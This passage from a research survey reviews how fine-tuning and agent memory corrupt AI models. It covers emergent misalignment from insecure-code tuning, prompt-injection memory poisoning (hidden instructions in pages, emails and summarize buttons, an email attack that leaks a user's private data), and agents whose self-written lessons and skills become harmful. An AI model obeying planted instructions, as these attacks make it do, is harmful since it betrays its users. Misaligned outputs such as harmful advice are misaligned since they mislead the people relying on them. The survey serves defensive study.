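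The loss of safety may be avoidable. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes a method that estimates the safety risk throughout training and restricts the weight changes accordingly. With both harmless and hostile data, the method preserved the safety of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and kept them competitive at the customer's task. It suits a hosted service because the provider runs the training and the customer can't switch the protection off. These results don't show whether it works on the much larger models that providers sell.

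### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also damage behaviour unrelated to the training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help and the answer was code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning.

As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But it also told people that AI should enslave humans, and it answered harmless questions with harmful advice. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (malicious or otherwise contrary to what its developers intended), while the original GPT-4o gave none. For a tuned GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. The researchers first reported this effect in February 2025 and call it *emergent misalignment*.

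Betley and colleagues compared the model with three controls. The first was trained on secure code, and the second on examples of complying with harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in its examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. None of the controls showed similar misalignment. The third control's result means that the flaws in the code can't explain the effect alone. They suggest that the effect depends on the intent that the assistant's answers seem to imply.

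The second control matters for classifying attacks. A model that has learned to comply with harmful requests does so without becoming broadly malicious. The insecure-code model mostly does the reverse, still refusing openly harmful requests while giving malicious answers to innocent ones. A provider that tests only refusals after tuning could miss this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore measures refusals separately from eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, and compares each tuned model with one trained on a matching harmless dataset.

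Emergent misalignment would be of little use to a malicious customer, because the model still refuses most of the requests the customer cares about. It would be more useful to an outsider who wants to sabotage the customer's product, particularly since Betley and colleagues could also plant the misalignment as a backdoor. But the outsider might need to control most of the dataset. Betley and colleagues cite an experiment with mixed data in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Emergent misalignment could also arise without an attacker, for example if a company tunes a model to write flawed code for its own security tests.

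### Does emergent misalignment replicate?

Fine-tuning on insecure code makes GPT-4o give some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but it does so much less reliably in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They point out that the well-known 20% rate of misaligned answers comes from questions the original team picked because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

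Their own test uses 240 unfinished sentences to compare each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. When given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek-V3.1 copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs. Three more did so in one run. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B each have over 200 billion parameters, and across all the models, the effect tended to be stronger in larger ones. If that pattern holds, the risk is greater for hosted services, because they let customers tune models too large for most customers to run on their own machines.

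Two in 12 isn't a general rate, because the training data also matters. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The closely related Llama-3.1-70B was one of Schreiber and Goldstein's inconsistent cases with insecure code. The two papers use different tests, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that bad advice may cause more misalignment than bad code.

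Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced the effect and found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses the misalignment. That fast recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length, so a short repair run may not fix a customer's model.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early helps. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model at intervals and looked for the last version without significant misalignment. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, that version had already learned 93% of the task on average. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model continued to improve at the task after its misalignment had begun to grow.

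The different models and Schreiber and Goldstein's criterion may each account for some of this, since a small amount of misalignment can fail to reach statistical significance. Schreiber and Goldstein also report that under adversarial prompts, their early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) interprets this to mean that early stopping suppresses the misalignment without removing it. Early stopping looks worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee that a model won't be misaligned.

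Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get the intermediate versions of GPT-4o from OpenAI's service, so they lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At 3% of the original rate, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7% of its task performance.

### Who still offers fine-tuning in late 2026

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues attacked. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, the company has also refused access to organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027.

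Existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI will retire tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that the only models still open to tuning were the GPT-4.1 family and, for reinforcement learning, o4-mini. OpenAI is retiring o4-mini on the same day, so if the customer is right, very little will be left to tune.

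Tessl, which sells tools for checking AI-written code, reports that OpenAI explained the decision in an email to developers. Tessl attributes the decision to newer models reducing the need for fine-tuning, so safety doesn't seem to be the stated reason.

Google still offers hosted fine-tuning for its Gemini models, though new models can take a while to become tunable. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer whose product ran on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro complained that Google planned to shut that model down in June 2026 and didn't yet allow tuning of any successor. *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026), from the news aggregator StreamingMeme, reported that month that Google's documentation listed Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series as tunable. The headline is misleading because the only Pro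 model listed is the older 2.5 Pro. Google also tunes open models such as Llama 3.1 for customers.

Henderson and colleagues named Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as other companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to, but their brief dates from the GPT-3.5 period and cannot be relied on for what those companies sell now.

### How far the damage spreads

A fine-tuning job usually changes only one customer's copy of the model. A tester who compares the provider's base model before and after the job will find no durable influence, but may find a great deal of it by making the same comparison on the customer's endpoint. Poisoned ratings or chat logs, by contrast, could affect every user of the next model trained on them.

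One copy can still reach many people if the customer builds a public product on it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school chatbot whose operator trusts the original model's safety training and doesn't notice that fine-tuning has weakened it. The students never agreed to use a modified model and may not know they are using one.

People also share tuned models with each other. These are mostly open models, since a hosted service for closed ones doesn't hand over the weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines tuned models published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and reused by other organisations. Those organisations have to decide whether to deploy, block or repair a model without knowing fully how its maker trained it.

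If the damage is confined to a hosted copy, the provider can simply delete that copy, because the base model is unharmed. Retiring the base model also removes the models tuned from it, so OpenAI's October shutdown will remove any bad tuned models along with the good ones. It won't remove the datasets, which customers may well reuse to tune a replacement from another company. An outsider who poisoned one of those datasets in 2024 would then influence a model that didn't exist at the time, from a provider they had never dealt with.

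## How does text an agent reads become a lasting memory?

Text becomes a lasting memory when an agent, or software that monitors its conversations, saves it where the agent will look in later sessions. This involves no training, so the model's weights don't change. An attacker doesn't need to be a customer to plant a memory, because agents also save text from web pages, emails and documents that other people wrote.

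### What an agent stores and how it finds it again

The software around the model keeps an agent's memory in a file or database. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of long-term memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the agent's surroundings, such as a preference or a company policy. Experience memory records past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds instructions, often called skills, that the agent can load and follow when a similar task comes up.

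Agents also differ in which component decides what to save. In some, the language model calls a memory tool during the conversation, as ChatGPT does. In others, a separate program reads the conversation and picks out what to keep.

The saved material then has to get back into the model's context. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) compares four common designs. The simplest keeps resending the conversation history and drops the oldest part when the history no longer fits. Another cuts past conversations into short pieces and fetches the eight closest in meaning to the user's latest message. A third keeps a list of facts and shows the model the whole list every time. The fourth, an open-source system called Mem0, uses a second language model to reduce each exchange to short facts and reconcile them with those already stored. Mem0 later fetches the ten most relevant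 facts.

An attacker needs the agent to save a planted record, fetch it in a later session, and act on it. In the notation used earlier, saving a memory is part of $U$ and fetching it is part of $F$, so a planted record that the software never fetches is in the system state but has no effect.

### Why a memory gets more trust than its source

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a drinks company's web page, and hidden text on the page gets the agent to save a note that the user prefers the company's brand. When the agent reads the page, its context may label the text as coming from a website, and the developer may have trained the model to be wary of instructions from such sources. The saved note has no such label. A month later, it appears in a list of facts about the user, alongside facts the user did provide.

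Das and colleagues point out that the software often puts memories into the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which models learn to trust highly. A defence that checks web pages and emails for suspicious instructions won't check the planted note, because it no longer arrives in either form. Training a model to respect its system prompt normally protects against prompt injection, but here it may make the planted note more effective.

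An agent could treat the note more cautiously if it knew where the note came from, but according to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track this.

### Four ways to write a memory

Dash and colleagues identify four *write channels*, which differ in what starts the write and what determines the content:

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
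| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to save something | The instruction itself |
| System prompt | Material that seems to fit a standing rule, such as to save relevant information | The model's judgement |
| Compaction | The context fills up or the session ends | The model's summary of the session |
| Experience to procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task, recovers from an error or receives a correction | The model's judgement of which steps are reusable |

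They also list nine vulnerabilities that let outsiders exploit these channels. The explicit channel is open to ordinary prompt injection. If a web page contains an instruction to remember something, the model may follow it as though the user had given it.

An attacker who uses the system-prompt channel can get a false statement saved without giving an order, because the standing rule on what to save is usually vague and a statement that looks useful can qualify. The model also has trouble tracking which source each statement in a crowded context came from.

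In *compaction*, the model summarises a long session so that the agent can continue without the full text. The prompts for these summaries typically don't tell the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources. An attacker can also influence when compaction happens, since a long document fills the context and can trigger it while the attacker's text is still there.

All three channels have two more weaknesses. Material from every source shares one context, and nothing checks a record after the model decides to save it and before it is written. The last two vulnerabilities concern skills, which the agent also saves without inspection and may build on each time it uses them.

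The number nine shouldn't be taken too literally, because Dash and colleagues describe the missing check on skills as equivalent to the missing check on other records. Knowing the channels is more useful to a defender, because blocking explicit commands to remember something would leave three other channels open.

### Six attacks on two agents

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to test six classes of attack:

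- *Explicit command insertion* tells the agent to save something.
- *Conditional command insertion* tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes".
- *Salience-driven compaction poisoning* repeats a claim in the same or different words, so that the summary treats it as important.
- *Policy-conformant fact injection* presents a false claim as ordinary knowledge worth keeping.
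- *False precedent insertion* supplies a made-up record of a past task that went well.
- *Skill-procedure insertion* gets a harmful step into a task that the agent then saves as a skill.

Each of the 3,240 test cases hides one attack in material that the agent handles during a task, such as a file or an email. The researchers then look for the attacker's instruction in the agent's memory. If it is there, they open a new session, ask a related question, and check whether the response reflects the instruction. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the open model GPT-OSS-120B:

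| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used once saved | HERMES: saved | HERMES: used once saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Conditional command | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Compaction | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| False fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| False precedent | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Skill | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% |

The "used" figures cover only attacks that the agent had saved, so the chance that an attack is both saved and used is the product of the two rates. For a conditional command, that chance is about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on HERMES. Averaged over the attack classes, it is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES.

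Because both agents ran the same model, the difference must come from the surrounding software. HERMES has a looser rule about what to save and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also copies saved memories into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. These features help HERMES remember more of what its user wants, but they also make it easier to poison.

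The exact percentages may not carry over to agents that use other models or receive outside text differently. In the email, Slack and web tests, the attack arrived in a block labelled as external data instead of through the agent's own tools, and the agent had instructions to treat that block as untrusted. A real agent without those instructions might be more vulnerable.

### From queries to a single email

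Early attacks on agent memory required the attacker to edit the memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, MINJA, that requires only an ordinary account on an agent whose users all share one memory. The agent saves past questions along with its reasoning. When a new question arrives, it retrieves the records of the most similar past questions as examples to follow.

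In one experiment, the attacker wanted a medical agent to fetch patient B's records whenever someone asked about patient A. The attacker asked ordinary questions about patient A, adding a false explanation for why the agent should look under patient B. The agent repeated this explanation in its reasoning, which went into memory. The attacker then asked similar questions with less and less of the explanation, and the agent filled in the missing part from its saved examples. By the end, the memory contained normal-looking questions paired with corrupted reasoning, which the agent could reuse when another person asked about patient A.

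Dong and colleagues tested three agents running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's questions, and later gave the attacker's intended result for 76.8% of other users' questions on average. That second rate averaged 57% for patient records and 99% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

The memories in these experiments were small, which may have helped the attacker. They started empty or with four records, and other users asked only 30 to 50 unrelated questions alongside the attacker's 10 to 15. In a further test on patient records, raising the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100 cut the success rate from 69% to 31%, but the rate stayed above 80% on two other tasks. The larger obstacle for the attacker is that the attack relies on a shared memory. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker has to get into the victim's account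 first.

An attacker can get around that obstacle by sending the victim an email. Das and colleagues built a simulated email assistant and sent it one malicious message. When the user asked the assistant to read the inbox, it saved a hidden instruction from the message. The instruction had no effect until the user brought up a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, in a later session. The assistant then emailed the user's private details to the attacker.

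The table shows how often this worked when 100 harmless sessions came between the email and the sensitive conversation:

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% | 0% |
| List of facts | 85% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% |
| Search over past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Resent conversation history | 100% | 60% |

Success rates were low without memory, which confirms that the memory carries the attack from one session to the next. With Gemini, success did not decline steadily between the first session and the hundredth, but it depended on which harmless sessions came in between. When Das and colleagues shuffled those sessions, results for two of the designs varied widely.

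These figures are for a well-prepared attacker. An automated search, given the assistant's system prompt and details of its memory design, wrote the emails and refined them against a copy of the assistant. Das and colleagues argue that a real attacker could do the same by building a replica of a public product.

The planted instruction works like a backdoor, except that the attacker acts only once. The victim supplies the trigger by asking about their taxes.

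### Documents that anyone might open

The attacker doesn't need to know who the victim is. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents a user might give an assistant to read, such as news articles, legal filings and code. They developed a reusable template that could carry many different false memories. Some were preferences or beliefs meant to influence what the assistant said. Others were rules for an agent's actions, such as where to upload files.

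They tested saving and use separately. For the second test, they put false memories into the assistant's memory themselves, so that a model which rarely saved them could still take part. The results below are for models that control their own memory tool, and the "used" figures are for later requests on a related subject, once the false memory was in the context:

| Model | False preference: saved | False preference: used | False rule: saved | False rule: used |
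|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 54% | 92% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 69% | 7% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 83% | 67% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95% | 78% | 81% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96% | 85% | 89% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom saved a false rule, but when its memory already contained one, it followed the rule in 60% of tests. Rarely saving false rules would therefore give little protection if one got into its memory another way, for instance from a model that shared the same store and saved them more often.

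The software that retrieves memories fetched the false one for 90% to 98% of related requests but only 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. An attacker who wants to influence holiday bookings therefore has to write a memory that seems relevant to travel and wait for the user to plan a trip. When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all the steps for related requests, the attacker's preferences affected 41% to 74% of conversations and the attacker's rules affected 3% to 66% of agent tasks, depending on the model.

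The wording of the attack mattered a lot. With a simpler attack that disguised the false memory as a customer review, GPT-5.5 saved only 4% of false preferences, while DeepSeek V4-Pro still saved 79%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers gave it a memory setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. As with OpenClaw and HERMES, the risk depends partly on how the developer builds the memory system.

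The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Because these attempts reused attacks that had succeeded in the main experiment, they show that the attack works on real products but not how often a new attempt would succeed. The researchers tested only whether the assistants saved the memory, not whether they used it later.

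*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested an attack in which the attacker publishes a source and waits for someone to give it to an agent. The agents were OpenClaw and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the experiments did not test Anthropic's own models. The user gave the agent a source containing a quiz question and asked for the answer. The source also contained an instruction to remember a rule, such as inviting a certain account to every new calendar event.

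OpenClaw saved the rule in 74% of tests and Claude Code in 67%. In later sessions, OpenClaw carried out the rule in 56% of tests and Claude Code in 82%. Since 82% is higher than 67%, it can't be the share of all attacks on Claude Code that succeeded. It presumably covers only sessions that began with the rule in memory.

The source's format also mattered. OpenClaw saved the rule 99% of the time from plain text, 67% from a PDF and 55% from an image. Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent needs an extra step to read a PDF or an image, and is then more likely to treat the contents as untrusted.

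They conclude that the attack doesn't consistently fade as the agent does other work, though their data suggest that it fades a little. After five harmless interactions, the attack's success rate was 3 to 37 percentage points lower in all eight combinations of agent and task. Das and colleagues found no such decline over 100 sessions, so how well a planted memory persists probably depends on the agent and the task.

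### Storing an instruction and acting on it

An agent can store a malicious instruction without acting on it. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* measured both storage and execution in 29 commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the two-session attack described earlier, the planted compliance rule requires the agent to copy outgoing email to the attacker's address.

Averaged over the 29 models, the attacker's address was in memory after the first session in 70% of runs, and the agent emailed the attacker in 36%. The first figure is high partly because the user had asked the agent to look up compliance rules and save them, so it doesn't measure how often a model would store such a rule without being asked.

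Models that stored the rule equally often could act on it at very different rates. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 both stored the address in all ten runs, but GPT-5 emailed the attacker in one run and GPT-5.1 did so in all ten.

Three models stored the address in most runs and never emailed the attacker, which looked like evidence that they could recognise a bad instruction in their own memory. But the user had asked only for a draft of a project update and hadn't supplied any news to put in it. The three models almost never sent an email to anyone. In a follow-up, the user supplied the news and asked the agent to send the email:

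| Model | Address stored (first test) | Emailed attacker when asked for a draft | Emailed attacker when asked to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 6 of 20 |

GPT-5.4 never emailed the attacker in the original test but did so every time in the follow-up. The follow-up changed both the request and the available information, so it's unclear which change mattered. This reversal shows that a harmless result in one test is weak evidence that a stored instruction will stay harmless.

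The form of the stored instruction seems to matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes stored the attacker's address, but only as part of a security warning. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5 emailed the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs where they had stored a plain instruction to forward email. They never did so in the 23 runs where their memory contained a warning, a note to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address. A test that only counts how often an agent saves something would miss this difference.

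The instruction can also survive outside the agent's memory. When the experimenters removed the tool for reading saved memories, three other models searched the organisation's documents again, found the original rule and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. Someone who deletes a poisoned record therefore also has to find the source document, or the agent may read it again. The tools and emails in this study were simulated, so its rates don't predict how often an attack on a real company would succeed.

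### Companies that plant recommendations

Security researchers have planted memories in real assistants. Das and colleagues list demonstrations against ChatGPT and Gemini, and Dash and colleagues cite Rehberger's 2025 demonstration against Gemini. Most of these were proofs of concept that the developers soon patched.

The clearest evidence that these attacks are used outside research comes from marketing. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one sends the user's assistant a prompt that the company wrote into the link. It tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, and calls the practice *AI Recommendation Poisoning*. According to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation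 Poisoning* (2026), Microsoft's researchers came across the practice while investigating prompt injection.

These are counts of attempts to plant a memory, and they show that ordinary businesses consider an assistant's memory worth trying to influence. They don't measure how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anyone got worse advice as a result.

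The laboratory results can't fill that gap because the buttons deliver the company's instruction in what looks like the user's own message. The assistant therefore has more reason to obey it than an instruction it finds on a web page. Das et al. and Dash et al. both assume that the attacker can't write to the agent in the user's name. An assistant that ignored every instruction in web pages and emails could still save a company's recommendation from one of these buttons.

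The user may have trouble noticing the result, because a biased recommendation looks much like an honest one. If the assistant keeps its memories as a list, the user can read it and delete the planted entry. But Das and colleagues note that designs that search past conversations or stored facts by meaning leave the user no trace to inspect.

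## What goes wrong when agents write their own lessons and skills?

An agent that writes its own lessons can learn the wrong thing from a task that seemed to go well, then repeat the mistake in later tasks. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause it by setting up the experience that the agent learns from.

### How an agent improves without new weights

Designs differ mainly in what the agent stores. In Reflexion, the agent writes a short comment on why an attempt failed and reads it before trying again. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a library of working programs that grows as it explores (*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, 2026). ReasoningBank stores general strategies drawn from successes and failures, and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) accumulates advice in the model's context.

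A customer service agent of this kind might go through the following loop:

1. *Attempt.* A customer demands a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow, and the agent grants it.
2. *Judge.* The customer leaves a high rating, so the agent counts the task as a success. Other designs run a test or ask a language model for a verdict.
3. *Write.* The agent notes that refunds make customers happy.
4. *Retrieve.* Another customer complains about a late parcel. The software finds the note because the two situations are similar, and adds it to the context.
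5. *Act.* The agent offers a refund that the customer never asked for. The customer is pleased, and the new rating seems to confirm the lesson.

### Why the loop resembles training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe such an agent with the formula

$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$$

where $\theta$ covers the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow, $\tau$ is the record of an attempt, and $r$ is the feedback. This is the update rule $U$ under another name. It applies equally to an agent that retrains its weights and to one that edits a text file, since both compress experience into something that changes later behaviour.

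An agent that writes its own lessons and skills learns from whatever tasks come in, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model chooses the examples. Often the only label is the agent's own judgement of how a task went, so a wrong judgement in step 2 has much the same effect as a wrong label in a training set.

The resemblance has limits, because a lesson has an effect only when the software loads it, and even then the model may not follow it. Lessons also aren't tied to one model. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took a filtered set of skills that one model had written and gave it to four others. On 25 test tasks, the four models' success rates were 8 to 16 percentage points higher than with three basic handwritten skills. Harmful skills would presumably transfer too.

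### Failures without an attacker

Shao and colleagues call harmful change of this kind *misevolution*. In one experiment, a coding agent running on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and writing down strategies. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them in its context, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

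The strategies came from ordinary bug fixing, so the agent hadn't practised anything harmful. But it was compared only with an agent that had no memory, which doesn't show whether the lessons themselves weakened the refusals or whether any block of coding advice would have done the same.

The refund problem also appeared in their tests. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with records of past tasks and the feedback on them. Agents with these records in memory acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, while agents without them never did. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the 71.8% figure doesn't measure how often agents acquire a misleading history.

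In a second test, the agent built up its own history over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By contrast, Shao and colleagues found that safety declined gradually in models that retrained their own weights. The sudden decline comes from one scenario with one model, but it suggests that a single misleading success can be enough to make an agent's behaviour much worse.

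Lessons can also do harm as they accumulate. Shang and colleagues had an agent attempt 50 difficult command-line tasks in five rounds, write skills after each round, and load every skill it had written. It solved 48% of the tasks with 35 skills, 62% with 105, and 50% with 179. Some skills were harmful on their own, while others did harm only when loaded alongside conflicting advice.

The evidence for this rise and fall is weak because the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. The full collection still raised the success rate on a set of simpler tasks from 57.5% to 65.5%.

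### One user's rule in another user's answer

When several people share an agent, a lesson that correctly records what one person meant can lead to wrong answers for others. For example, someone might ask a hospital's database agent how many patients the hospital had "last year" and explain that they mean the past 12 months. If the agent stores that interpretation, a colleague who asks the same question but means the calendar year could get the wrong number.

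*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 local rules like this one. It paired each rule with up to three later tasks that a GPT-4o agent could complete correctly without the rule. Two of the three test sets used hospital records, with a shared memory like the one Dong and colleagues attacked with MINJA. The third simulated a Slack workspace in which the agent could see everyone's past conversations.

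The table shows how often the stored rule changed the later result. In the last column, a language model rewrote each record before the agent saved it, to remove rules that applied only to the original user:

| Test set | Original records | Rewritten records |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-III) | 60% | 41% |
| Hospital records (eICU) | 71% | 33% |
| Slack workspace | 57% | 6% |

These rates show that an agent readily applies a rule outside the situation it came from. The researchers chose rules that would cause errors if the agent reused them, so the rates don't measure how often colleagues mislead each other in practice.

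Rewriting worked well for Slack because the shared memory consisted of conversation. The hospital agent also stored the program it had written to answer each question, so removing a sentence such as "round costs to the nearest dollar" left the rounding in the program, and the agent copied it for the next user. Rules about the overall method were the hardest to remove because they affected the structure of the whole program.

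Users may not notice the error either. On eICU, 98% of the failures with the original records were wrong answers instead of missing ones.

### Attacks on the loop

*MemoryGraft* (2025) exploits the agent's tendency to copy what worked before. The attacker hides made-up records of successful tasks in a harmless-looking document, such as a software project's README file. The agent reads the file and stores the records alongside its own experience. When a later request is close to the records in wording or meaning, the software retrieves them and the agent follows the unsafe procedure they describe.

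The attacker doesn't need a special trigger, and the effect lasts until somebody purges the memory. The attack resembles the false precedents in the MPBench tests.

In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, the attacker supplies only practice tasks and can't write to the agent's memory. The agent works through the tasks and turns the experience into a skill that contains a backdoor. The paper notes that methods for building skills this way implicitly treat the agent's experience as trustworthy.

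The Zombie Agents attack plants an instruction that later memory updates can reinforce, keeping the unauthorised behaviour going across sessions, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026). This could defeat a memory system that prunes old entries, because a renewed entry looks recent. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* cites high success rates for the attack against open-source models.

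Skills may be a better target for attackers than other stored text. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) compared attacks through session context, memory and reusable skills, and found skills the most vulnerable overall. This is possibly because a skill is a procedure for the agent to carry out, while a stored fact has to influence a decision before it affects what the agent does.

### Lessons that are true but don't transfer

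An attacker can mislead an agent with a rule that is correct for one question but wrong for another. For example, "Count each patient only once" is the right rule for counting how many people received a drug, but the wrong one for counting how many doses the hospital gave. Yang and colleagues included a rule of this kind among their harmless examples. To corrupt the dose count, an attacker could ask how many people received the drug, state the rule, and wait for the agent to save it without noting when it applies.

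A lesson does harm when the software retrieves it for a task where it is incorrect. A check of whether a lesson is true usually looks at the task that produced it. The lesson is correct for that task, so it passes. Shang and colleagues point out this limitation in Voyager, which checks that a skill completes its intended task but not whether the skill makes other tasks go worse.

Shao and colleagues found a similar problem with tools that agents write for themselves. Each of their 25 pairs of tasks began with a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, followed by a similar but risky one, such as unpacking an archive whose file names could direct the contents to a protected part of the system. Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In nearly half of those cases, the tool itself was secure and the danger came from how the agent applied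 it, so inspecting the tool after the first task would have found nothing wrong.

Checking each lesson separately can also miss how the lessons work together. Lin and colleagues describe MemForm, a benchmark in which changing the selection or order of an agent's stored experiences can change its behaviour, even though each experience remains valid. An attacker may therefore be able to change an agent's behaviour by influencing which true experiences it keeps, without adding a false one.

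A check could catch a lesson that doesn't transfer by trying it on tasks outside $C$. Those tasks are hard to choose because nobody knows in advance everything users will ask. A more direct remedy is to store the conditions with the lesson, such as who taught it and for which question, and to check them before reuse. Yang and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it.

### Can people read and delete the lessons?

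The best argument against treating these lessons like training is that they are usually text or code, so people can search for a specific lesson and delete it, which they can't do with a model's weights. For example, a manager who wonders why the agent keeps offering refunds can find the note in its memory and remove it.

Lin and colleagues describe experiments in which agents taking notes sometimes recorded a user's claim more confidently than the user had stated it. In these experiments, editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. They also describe VerificAgent, a system in which people audit candidate memories before the agent can use them.

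Shao and colleagues instructed the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision. This raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% without retraining, but recovered less than a third of the earlier drop.

There appear to be no published figures on how often people review the lessons agents write, and the usual design doesn't require review. Shang and colleagues report that existing systems generally put a new skill into use immediately, and they name ACE as an example.

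Their own agent wrote over 30 skills per round from 50 tasks. One person could read that many, but would have to compare them with each other to find conflicts, and 179 skills make 15,931 pairs. A reviewer also has no reason to check the skills when the agent gives a wrong answer confidently.

Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough, because the agent writes new lessons with the old ones in its context. After their agent's performance fell, Shang and colleagues removed eight skills that they had identified as harmful. In a separate test, they also removed the skills derived from those eight:

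| Skills in use | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Round 3, at the peak | 62.3% |
| Round 5 | 50.0% |
| Round 5 without the eight harmful skills | 51.7% |
| Round 5 without those skills or their descendants | 56.7% |

In one example, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of a program led the agent to write two more, on merging and rebasing code. Both remained after the researchers deleted the original, and the agent kept failing four of seven related test tasks. An ordinary operator couldn't have found all the skills derived from the original, because existing skill libraries don't record which skills the agent had in its context when it wrote a new one.

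The example is better evidence than the percentages, because with 50 tasks and three attempts at each, the 1.7-point gain from deleting the eight skills amounts to only two or three attempts. Shang and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that no later repair can restore the agent's earlier performance. An operator who had saved a copy of the round-3 skills could reload it and lose only what the agent had learned since.

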